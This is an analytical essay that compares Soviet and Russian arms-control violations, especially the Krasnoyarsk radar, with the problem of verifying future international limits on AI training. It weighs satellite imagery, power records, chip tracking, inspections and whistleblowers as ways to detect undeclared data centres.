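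Krepon's comparison is strongest on the official denials. In both cases Moscow offered an innocent technical explanation and kept repeating it after American officials rejected it. The cases still differ somewhat, because the Soviet explanation was partly true, while the Russian claim about the missile's range could only be right or wrong. Krepon noted that flight tests apparently contradicted the Russian claim.

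The comparison is weaker on motive. Soviet planners broke the ABM Treaty to save money on a radar they could have built legally elsewhere, whereas Russian planners, if Krepon is right, broke the INF Treaty because they wanted the kind of missile it banned. Dobrynin's memoirs are good evidence that some Soviet officials disliked the INF Treaty in 1987, but they cannot show why a different government developed a missile decades later. Krepon's explanation is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the explanation of the radar, which is based on party files and a participants' memoir.

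Krepon also thought that Trump's withdrawal let Moscow share the blame for the treaty's end, and that it gave both countries' militaries back weapons that Reagan and Gorbachev had taken away. The withdrawal freed the United States to build such missiles, but it left Russia's in place, just as the SALT II decision of 1986 had left the Soviet Union's.

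## The conservative argument from proven cheating to distrust

Many American conservatives thought that Soviet violations raised a larger question than how to respond to each one. They asked whether the United States should make arms control agreements with Moscow at all. They had worked out most of their argument before the public heard of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and it ran roughly as follows:

1. The Soviet Union breaks its agreements deliberately.
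2. If the United States has caught it in some violations, there are probably others that nobody has detected.
3. Democracies seldom respond when they catch a dictatorship cheating.
4. Agreements therefore restrain only the side that keeps its word.

Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican on the Intelligence Committee, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in a summer 1983 article, "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" The Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), a White House file, contains the article and an October memorandum in which national security adviser William Clark recommended it to Reagan as "important conceptual background". A stamp on the memorandum indicates that Reagan saw it, about three months before he sent Congress the first compliance report.

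### Was the cheating habitual?

The General Advisory Committee, an independent panel, made the most ambitious attempt to show a pattern of Soviet cheating. In 1984 Congress demanded the panel's study of Soviet conduct from 1958 to 1983. The committee's chairman, William Graham, later became science adviser and told a July 1988 meeting with Reagan that he objected to the ABM Treaty. According to Time, the committee concluded that the Soviet Union had committed "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements it had joined. Reagan never called the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach.

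Reagan received the General Advisory Committee's study in December 1983 and held it for ten months, while he was taking a softer tone toward Moscow in an election year. Conservative Republican senators pressed him to release it. The law quoted in the Reagan Library's *General Advisory Committee Report* finally gave him 30 days to hand it over. In his covering letter, also in the Reagan Library text, he told Congress that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the committee's methods or conclusions, and he did not endorse them himself.

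The Arms Control Association dismissed the study as "largely stale claims". That is a weak objection to a historical study, because old violations are still evidence of a country's habits. But some of the study's charges had little to do with Soviet promises to the United States. One concerned Soviet aircraft carriers passing through the Turkish straits, allegedly in breach of a 1936 convention that the United States had never signed.

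Senators compiled longer lists. In February 1984 James McClure, an Idaho Republican, put one in the Congressional Record, in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984). He listed the SS-19 missile under "violations and circumventions", although it broke no rule the Soviets had accepted. He also listed six battle-management radars in the Soviet interior, but the administration objected to the location of only one, at Krasnoyarsk.

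Three years later, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1987), Senator Jesse Helms said that the latest presidential report contained 22 violations, "or over 50 violations, depending on how categories are counted". McClure, citing a Defense Department book, had counted more than 50 Soviet treaty violations since 1917. Helms, citing a Senate committee, gave a figure of 250 for a similar period. Totals that vary this much are poor evidence of how often the Soviet Union cheated, and neither senator said how many obligations it had kept.

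Distrust could also distort how people read evidence. A new formula for estimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests corrected an error in the old one, and later research supported the change. But Wallop saw little reason to prefer the new formula, and wrote that American geophysicists had lobbied for it because they were distressed at repeatedly implicating Moscow.

A more recent review, *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), is more careful. Christopher Ford, then an Assistant Secretary of State under President Trump, reviewed 35 years of American compliance assessments. In the version that the State Department published, he describes periods when "fidelity to promises took a back seat" to competition with the United States, and others when compliance improved and the Kremlin accepted more transparency. Ford had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow, since his administration had left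 the INF Treaty over a Russian violation the year before.

His account fits Krasnoyarsk, where Brezhnev's government approved the radar and Gorbachev's agreed to tear it down. Helms said that Marxist-Leninist ideology was "totally incompatible" with the balanced, verifiable agreements Americans wanted, and that there was no hope for arms control until Soviet leaders abandoned it. That explanation fits less well, because both governments were Communist but treated the same obligation differently.

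### What Krasnoyarsk added

In his 1983 article, Wallop mentioned five large Soviet radars that could help direct a nationwide missile defence. He thought the United States would "probably never have absolute proof" of what they were for, short of seeing them used in a war. Krasnoyarsk made the conservative case much easier to explain, because a map was enough to show that the treaty did not allow an early-warning radar there.

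The Krasnoyarsk case also strengthened the charge of bad faith. Reagan wrote in March 1987 that the Soviets had been "designing and programming a prospective violation" while negotiating a new agreement on offensive weapons. The dates support him, since Moscow approved the site after long study and only three months after signing SALT II. Soviet diplomats then gave a false explanation for years.

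After Shevardnadze admitted the violation in 1989, conservatives no longer had to ask Americans to trust secret intelligence about it. The Federation of American Scientists had predicted in 1984 that "few, if any, of the alleged violations can be proven", but it was wrong about the most important charge.

The admission did not confirm everything conservatives had said about the radar, however. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation analyst Manfred Hamm described it as part of a Soviet decision to subvert the ABM Treaty shortly after signing it. He wanted the United States to abrogate the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence. Soviet records instead suggest that Moscow knowingly broke the treaty for reasons of cost and convenience, which is different from joining it in order to cheat.

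### From a known violation to hidden ones

The White House was cautious in inferring hidden violations from known ones. The fact sheet it gave Congress with the first compliance report said that known violations did indirect harm by "inducing suspicion about the existence of undetected violations". The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* pointed out that the Carter administration had conceded in its 1978 report to the Senate that some cheating under SALT II might go undetected.

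McClure cited a precedent from the 1930s, quoting Winston Churchill's complaint that Germany had secretly turned the 10,000-ton warships it was allowed to build into 26,000-ton ships. The example is a reminder that a government can hide even very large weapons, but it does not show how much a different government is hiding fifty years later.

In a table he gave the Senate in February 1987, Helms tried to count the weapons the Soviets might be hiding. He started with 2,573 long-range missiles and bombers, then raised the total to 4,019 by adding weapons in disputed or estimated categories. The higher total included 905 missiles for reloading launchers after a first salvo. American intelligence had seen Soviet crews practise reloading silos in 1980, so it was reasonable to expect some spare missiles, but the quantities were partly guesses. Helms counted 200 SS-16 missiles in service and another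 200 as their reloads, although estimates of the whole stock at Plesetsk ran from 40 to 200. SALT mainly limited launchers, so storing a spare missile did not necessarily violate it.

A simple calculation shows how much one proven violation should change an estimate of hidden ones. Suppose Moscow was either a systematic cheat, with an 80 percent chance of hiding a serious violation, or an occasional cheat, with a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that an analyst in early 1983 thought there was a 30 percent chance that it was systematic. The analyst's estimate of the chance of a hidden violation would be:

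0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The analyst then learns about Krasnoyarsk. If a systematic cheat is twice as likely as an occasional one to build such a radar, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives this chance that Moscow is systematic:

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.46

The chance of a hidden violation then rises from 38 percent to about 48 percent. If a systematic cheat is six times as likely to build the radar, the chance rises to about 63 percent.

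These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that the answer depends heavily on how strongly the violation points to one kind of government over the other. Krasnoyarsk was probably only moderate evidence. A government bent on secret cheating would have had good reason not to start with an 86-metre building, and an occasional cheat might have chosen the same site to save money. The years of false explanations are a reason to use a somewhat higher ratio.

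The calculation also leaves out the fact that American satellites found the radar years before it could operate, which is a reason to expect them to find other large installations. Suspicion should therefore have grown most about activities that satellites could not see well. The conservatives were right about the most important of these, a large secret Soviet biological weapons programme that breached a convention with no provision for routine inspections.

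### Do democracies respond?

Wallop based his account of democratic weakness on Fred Iklé's 1961 article about what happens after a violation is detected. As long as the violator denies everything, he wrote, politicians may doubt that their evidence will convince the public. Those who promoted the agreement also fear for their reputations. A leader who does announce a violation has to propose a costly new policy to make up for it, and some negotiation is always under way that makes this "not a good time". Allies then give one another further reasons to keep quiet.

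McClure thought the United States had behaved this way before the Second World War. He told the Senate that the country had continued to observe the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s even after Japan publicly abandoned them.

Much of what Wallop described happened in the July 1988 White House debate over Krasnoyarsk. He had identified real obstacles to a response, but he was too pessimistic about whether a democracy could overcome them, since Washington kept up its demand until Moscow gave way.

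### Whom did the agreements restrain?

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in October 1986 that the arrangement had become one-sided, writing that "Moscow can violate when it chooses" while Washington was expected to follow the letter of the agreement. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went further in Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, saying that when only one side keeps its commitments, the result is "unilateral disarmament" by that side.

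This was partly true of the rules Moscow was breaking, but the Soviets were observing other important limits. Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, told the Senate in 1987 that the SALT agreements had required the Soviet Union to dismantle 541 missile launchers since 1972, compared with 48 for the United States. He cited a Congressional Research Service estimate that continued observance would require the Soviets to dismantle another 306 strategic launchers by the end of the year, and the Americans 32. These figures somewhat overstate the agreements' effect, because the Soviets were often replacing old launchers with better ones. Still, a country that ignored its agreements would not have needed to dismantle launchers to stay within them.

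Wallop's better criticism of SALT did not depend on cheating. Under the 1972 limits on launchers, the Soviet Union replaced most of its single-warhead SS-11 missiles with SS-17s and SS-19s, which carried several warheads each. Wallop acknowledged that the replacement was not a direct violation, but he thought it had created the threat to American missiles that the talks were supposed to prevent.

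He therefore criticised McClure for implying that America's strategic problems would disappear if only the Soviets obeyed the treaties. He was just as impatient with Joseph Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, who had answered McClure's charges one by one. Wallop thought both men were arguing over trivialities while the Soviet arsenal grew. By that reasoning, even a perfect compliance record would not have made SALT a good agreement, so his distrust did not really rest on proof of violations.

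### The 93 to 2 vote and the senators' letter

On 17 February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution calling the radar "a clear violation" of the ABM Treaty and urging the Soviet Union to dismantle it. The leaders of both parties, Robert Byrd and Bob Dole, had initiated it. In September the Senate called for dismantlement again, as Reagan noted in a later report. The House also voted that year, and the senators who wrote to Reagan in 1988 said its vote was unanimous.

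The vote shows wide agreement about the radar but not about the conservative argument, because the resolution's main purpose was to support Reagan's arms control negotiations. Helms spoke against it for that reason, saying that it "condones Soviet SALT violations" by calling them merely an obstacle to new agreements. William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, thought the administration had wrecked arms control and called it "the Chicago Cubs of arms control". He opposed the resolution because he thought it praised the administration.

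Several Democrats accepted the finding and still defended the treaties. Tom Harkin of Iowa said the Soviets should be held accountable, but noted that experts disagreed about the radar's military significance. He considered Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) a greater threat to the ABM Treaty. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland demanded "strict compliance" and wanted the ABM Treaty and the SALT II limits reaffirmed. Paul Warnke and Robert McNamara had also rejected the Soviet explanation of the radar, but still supported arms control.

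Thomas Longstreth of the Arms Control Association, speaking to Time, proposed separating "the real compliance issues from the red herrings", and counted the radar and the SS-25 missile among the real ones. His position was stronger than that of the Federation of American Scientists, which had played down nearly all the charges in 1984. The federation was more convincing when it argued that the United States could answer most violations without giving up the treaty concerned. It warned that without the ABM Treaty, Soviet defences might eventually threaten the American submarine missiles that were hardest to attack, as well as British and French missiles.

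Rockefeller added that the United States could not credibly denounce Soviet violations while "unilaterally redefining the treaty's terms" to allow SDI. Some conservatives were vulnerable to this criticism. In *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, Symms (1985), an Idaho Republican, accused Moscow of using anti-aircraft missiles against ballistic missiles in "direct violation" of the ABM Treaty. He enclosed a speech by McClure defending an interpretation of the same treaty that would permit full development and testing of SDI.

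The 1988 letter asking Reagan to declare a material breach went further than the Senate's resolution. Powell attached the full list of its twenty signatories to his memorandum. Sixteen were Republicans, including moderates such as William Cohen of Maine as well as Helms, Wallop, McClure and Symms. The four Democrats were Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, Alan Dixon of Illinois, and Richard Shelby and Howell Heflin of Alabama. Concern about the radar crossed party lines, but far fewer Democrats supported the tougher response, and most of those who did were Southerners.

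### Rejecting agreements or demanding better ones

Conservatives who accepted most of the argument disagreed about what should follow from it. Helms called arms control negotiations with the Soviets a "delusion". He wanted Washington to refuse even to discuss reductions until Moscow had reversed its violations. He thought that funding harder-to-destroy missiles and bombers and a nationwide missile defence would do more good than any treaty. Wallop doubted that any wording could persuade the Soviets to undo their military gains.

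Reagan used much of the same evidence to argue for stricter agreements. In his 1987 compliance report he wrote that deep cuts in nuclear weapons made effective verification "indispensable" and that cheating was "simply not acceptable". Adelman also argued that taking arms control seriously meant taking compliance seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that, from the late 1960s, confidence in satellites had led American officials to relax their standards and consider limits they would once have thought impossible to verify.

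The votes of 1988 suggest that few senators wanted to block every agreement over the radar. In May, Symms proposed delaying the INF Treaty until the President certified that the Soviet Union was complying with the ABM Treaty. The Senate set his amendment aside by 85 to 11, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 566* (1988). But on 16 September, senators voted 81 to 0 for a resolution that no new strategic arms agreement could be concluded until Moscow corrected its ABM violations (Voteview, 1988). They were willing to use the radar as leverage over a new treaty on long-range weapons, but not to delay a treaty on shorter-range missiles that Reagan had already signed.

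Reagan's approach turned out better than Helms's. Helms had said in 1987 that a treaty requiring the Soviets to give up many more weapons than the Americans was "virtually nonnegotiable". Ten months later Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. If Washington had refused to discuss reductions, it could not have pressed the Soviets over Krasnoyarsk by withholding a START treaty.

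Nuclear testing is another example. The United States signed a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976 but had still not ratified it when Reagan sought better verification for it and for the 150-kiloton test limit. In September 1990, after the two governments added a new protocol, the Senate approved the treaty by 98 to 0, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* (1990). The Senate had heard about Soviet cheating for years but still accepted an agreement with Moscow when it was satisfied with the verification.

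### Russia and China in 2026

Officials in the second Trump administration have revived the complaint about one-sided restraint. In February 2026, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said at the conservative Hudson Institute that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if its rivals carried out nuclear tests and it did not, RFE/RL reported. Adelman made a similar argument in the 1980s. The strength of Yeaw's argument depends on the accusation that China carried out a nuclear test in June 2020, for which the public evidence is thin.

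Yeaw also pointed out that Russia had stopped fully implementing New START before the treaty expired that month, but he objected mainly to how little the treaty covered. He divided American, Russian and Chinese nuclear forces into six groups, with strategic and shorter-range weapons counted separately for each country. New START limited only two of the six. China could not have cheated on the treaty because it never joined. Like Wallop in 1983, Yeaw argued that the agreement would have been inadequate even if the other side had complied.

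He did not conclude that agreements were useless, which put him closer to Reagan than to Helms. He described the administration's policy as "America First arms control" but said this could not mean "America-only arms control", and that Washington would seek an arrangement including both Russia and China.

Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, also blamed Moscow and Beijing for much of the collapse. Writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, he said New START had been a "hollow shell" since Russia suspended it in 2023. He still recommended a new treaty with Russia, focused on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. Inspections are a sensible answer to distrust because they leave each side with less to take on faith. But Russia had stopped allowing them under New START, so the proposed treaty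 would depend on an obligation that Moscow had recently refused to carry out.

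## What evidence a compliance report on an AI agreement could use

The United States could prove its case about the Krasnoyarsk radar because the radar was huge, took years to build and was visible from space, and because the ABM Treaty restricted where such a radar could be located and which way it could face. Few proposed limits on AI have all of these advantages.

Governments have not yet agreed to limit advanced AI, but researchers have drafted agreements for them. One of the strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risk of AI causing human extinction. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and stop the most dangerous research.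 Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties would not trust one another. The activities that the agreement limited would determine what a compliance report could establish.

### Which rules outsiders could check

A duty to register every large data centre would be the closest AI equivalent to the ABM Treaty's radar rule. These buildings hold AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. An unregistered site would break the rule whatever its chips were doing, just as a warning radar in the wrong place broke the treaty before anyone switched it on. Construction is slow enough to give warning, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Outsiders can see the halls and the cooling and power equipment, but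 not the chips, the customers or the work the chips do.

Limits on chip holdings are harder to check from outside, because chips are easy to move and store. But few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the memory they need. Older chips are harder to account for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even known owners may not disclose where their chips are.

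Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The proposals that set a ceiling put it between 10²⁴ operations, in the MIRI draft, and 10²⁷. Nobody can see this number from outside, and a large site could exceed the lower limit very quickly. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would reach the two limits in:

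10²⁴ / (100,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours

10²⁷ / (100,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or nearly five months

A government could break the MIRI limit in an afternoon, between two satellite passes. Any warning would have to come from the construction of the site or the purchase of the chips.

Limits on what a model can do are less like the radar case. A government could show other countries good test results, but they would also need to know that it had tested the model it was using. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats verifying the results and verifying which model was tested as separate tasks. It adds that even if a score is verified to be below an agreed limit, the test may not measure the danger that worried the parties.

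Deployment, meaning the use of a finished model, is partly public. Outsiders can see that a company is selling access to a model, but not that a ministry is using one internally. Inspectors can look for the large buildings full of chips needed to run a model for millions of people, but software inside a drone needs no such building. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would be the hardest to check from outside, because a few people can develop a better training method without a distinctive building.

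### Satellite images and power records

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations and separately look for secret facilities. The same division would suit AI, and Baker and colleagues similarly separate declared from undeclared computing. Satellites help mainly with undeclared computing.

*Methodology*, by the research institute Epoch AI, is the best public guide to this kind of evidence. It explains how the institute finds and measures large AI sites. Analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate how much power the computing equipment uses from the number and size of the fans, and expect 80 percent of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But some Amazon buildings house tens of thousands of chips without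 any obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI thinks its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where analysts can often learn where to look from building permits and company statements.

Two cases from the Federation of American Scientists show how images can test an official account. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints. The Memphis case resembles Krasnoyarsk because the rule concerned the number of large objects,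 which anyone could count from above.

Neither case involved searching for an unknown site. The federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because many data centres look like other large buildings. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rate ordinary and infrared satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year, but they doubt that the images can distinguish AI data centres from others. This is a serious weakness if an agreement covers only AI.

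Electricity records could narrow the search, since data centres draw power steadily day and night while most offices do not. Analysts would need local records, because a 200-megawatt site would be too small to notice in national statistics. It would use about one six-thousandth of China's generating capacity, which is about 1,200 gigawatts according to the figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A foreign government could obtain local records only through cooperation or espionage.

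### Chip tracking, inspections and insiders

Chip tracking would follow each accelerator from the factory to a registered site. Scher and Thiergart say the methods for checking a chip's location are fairly straightforward, but warn that an owner could tamper with the chip or feed it false satellite-navigation signals. They think current chips are probably not secure enough. A tracking system would also have to include Chinese manufacturers, since some large Chinese sites run on Huawei's chips.

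Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Inspectors could start counting chips with existing technology, but only where a government let them in. They could not determine from a count what the chips had previously computed.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out:

- security features inside the chips, which would keep a record of their activity
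- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with rerunning part of the declared work to see whether it produces the same result.

The first would reveal the most, but it depends on trusting whoever made the chips, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. The other two could work with chips already in use. All three are still largely research projects, and Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) addresses one of these problems. A tap works only if it intercepts all or almost all communication, so its designers have to close every other route by which data could leave.

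The remaining three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, all of which rely on people. Governments could use these soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. If 200 people know about a secret site and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 percent. A government that chooses loyal staff and threatens their families would lower both figures and make the individual chances less independent.

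An agreement could make all this evidence easier to collect by banning interference with its collection. The ABM Treaty and several later agreements protected national technical means in this way. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, found ten such clauses and seven bans on concealment in its collection of treaties, all in agreements between two countries. An AI agreement with many members would therefore be doing something new if it included them. Both provisions would be worth including, because a compliance report could then treat deliberate concealment as a violation even if nobody learned what the government was hiding.

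### An undeclared site with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose an agreement requires governments to register every site with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s. American analysts notice a large unregistered complex but don't know that it contains 100,000 H100s.

An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then another 20 to 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses:

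100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 ≈ 145 megawatts for the computing equipment

145 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 174 to 203 megawatts for the whole site

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives similar estimates of 70 megawatts for the chips alone, about 150 with servers and networking, and up to 200 with newer, denser chips. At Epoch AI's usual cost per gigawatt, the site would cost about $5.5 billion.

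A site in Inner Mongolia shows what satellites might record. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the complex has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for computing. Images show land clearing in October 2023, a first working building by June 2025 and two more by August 2026. Analysts judged that the buildings were operating because the images showed coloured streaks, which moving fans leave, and other details such as parked cars. However, the analysts knew where to look because the site was never secret and officials held a ceremony when work began.

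At the hypothetical site, images would similarly show two or three years of construction, then spinning fans, but they would give only a rough number of chips. If the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the computing equipment might use between 104 and 203 megawatts. The chips also vary in efficiency. Horinger gets computing power equal to about 480 H100s from each megawatt, while the complex in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gets about 840. The analysts would therefore have to report a range of roughly 50,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents. Even the bottom of that range is five times the registration limit, so the uncertainty would not matter if they knew this was an AI site. If the limit were 100,000, they could not tell whether the site exceeded it.

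They would also have to consider innocent explanations. Ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining use similar buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. The site might also be a factory with a constant electrical load, though deliveries of raw materials would probably reveal that. Or the owner might have finished the building but not yet installed the chips.

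A careful report could raise the grade as further evidence ruled these explanations out:

| Evidence | What might still explain it | Justified finding |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of a working site | Cloud computing or cryptocurrency mining | Compliance concern, with no determination |
| Purchase records for about 100,000 accelerators that the owner has not accounted for elsewhere | The owner stored or resold the chips | Probable violation |
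| A former employee's detailed account that matches the images and records | The witness is lying or mistaken | Almost certain violation |
| Inspectors' count of the installed chips | Only a dispute about what the rule means | Violation |

If the government refused an inspection that the agreement required, the report could immediately call the refusal a violation while leaving the charge about the chips at a lower grade. The report should keep the two findings separate, unlike the 1984 report, which combined its findings on biological weapons and yellow rain.

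None of this evidence would support a finding that the government had exceeded a limit on training compute. Inspectors might count every chip and still not know whether the site was used to train a prohibited model or to serve customers. To find out, they would need reliable records from the hardware or testimony from people who ran the training.

Negotiators could make a violation easier to prove by requiring governments to register every computing site above 50 megawatts, including cloud centres and cryptocurrency mines. The two best innocent explanations for an unregistered site, that it is used for cloud computing or cryptocurrency mining, would then no longer be defences. Images of spinning fans could justify a judgement of "almost certainly" without purchase records or a witness. But many businesses with no connection to advanced AI would have to register, and some governments would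 consider that too great a burden.

A government could also build a data centre somewhere harder to observe by satellite. Teague and colleagues considered underwater data centres unlikely, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs and technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same failure rate, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Teague and colleagues worry more about underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings, where staff and deliveries would attract little notice. If a building's cooling equipment were hidden, the evidence might never reach the first row of the table.

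### The same chips in a hundred buildings

If the government divides its 100,000 chips among 100 sites with 1,000 each, every site uses about two megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that data centres of this size usually have air-cooled chillers, the same equipment that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. A site with 100 chips would fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. They cite a test of software that searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but only four in the test were that small.

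False alarms would be a problem even with better software. Suppose the country has 100 hidden sites and 10,000 ordinary buildings with similar cooling equipment, and a search finds half of the hidden sites but wrongly flags 5 percent of the ordinary buildings. Only 50 of the 550 flagged buildings would be real sites. Analysts could report no more than a compliance concern about any one of them, and inspectors would need hundreds of visits to identify the real sites.

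The sites might also be legal. Each is below the registration limit of 10,000 chips, so the government would break the rule only if it were written to add together all the chips one owner controls. The MIRI draft largely closes this gap by monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. But a limit that low is easy to break secretly, because satellites could not check it.

The best evidence would probably come from chip records. If inspectors had tracked every accelerator from the factory, 100,000 missing chips would leave an obvious gap in the accounts. Today that gap would not stand out, because a million chips are already unaccounted for, enough for ten such networks. If the government divided the chips among several sites, it would also need more deliveries and more technicians, any of whom might talk, and the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data to train one model together.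 Koopmanschap and Barten expect the data exchange to become less of an obstacle as developers find training methods that need less communication.

Without an informant or good chip records, an honest report would have to conclude that the evidence was insufficient to assess compliance. If invoices showed that one agency had bought the chips and sent them to unregistered addresses, the report could call the network a probable violation. Inspections of a few of those addresses could then confirm the violation.

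### Supporters and doubters

The Oxford report, one of the more optimistic assessments, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre, trusted by both sides, where they could check sensitive information without revealing it to each other. Baker and colleagues also think confidence in compliance is achievable. They argue that each of their six methods could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a government would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

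That argument is persuasive only if the methods fail independently, and some might not. A government that controlled a site's staff could intimidate whistleblowers, coach interviewees and let technicians tamper with the sensors. A more basic problem is that three of the six methods depend on technology that engineers have not yet built or properly tested. For now, a compliance report would have to rely mostly on satellites, intelligence and people willing to talk.

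Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful, though mainly about hidden sites. They expect governments to be able to monitor known data centres and new chips, as a last resort by shutting sites down or halting production. But they do not think governments can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if another government is actively hiding it. They concede that their estimate of what is detectable rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The problem could still grow, because as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations, the parties would have to lower their limits, and smaller sites would start to matter.

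In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. That is enough to check a registration duty, but a limit on computing power requires the details about chips and power use that images mostly lack. Heim also co-wrote the RAND paper, which treats satellites as a supplement to its six main methods, so doubt about satellites is compatible with some confidence in verification as a whole.

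Better technology would not settle how much doubt a government should accept. War on the Rocks compares the problem with the test ban talks of 1963, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Each government's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty was tolerable and did not come from seismologists. The two sides then signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. Negotiators on AI could make a similar choice by limiting only large data centres.

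## How Congress could require compliance reports on an AI agreement

There is not yet an AI agreement on which Congress could demand compliance reports. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions. No bill or resolution in Congress appears to require reports on whether either country keeps these promises, or on any later AI agreement.

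### The talks with China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. China calls it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

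The summit also produced a plan for a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the announcement, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Until they do, nobody can say that either country has failed to give a required warning.

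Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. There seems to be no public account of a formal session of the dialogue so far. But Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had reached an understanding on military AI.

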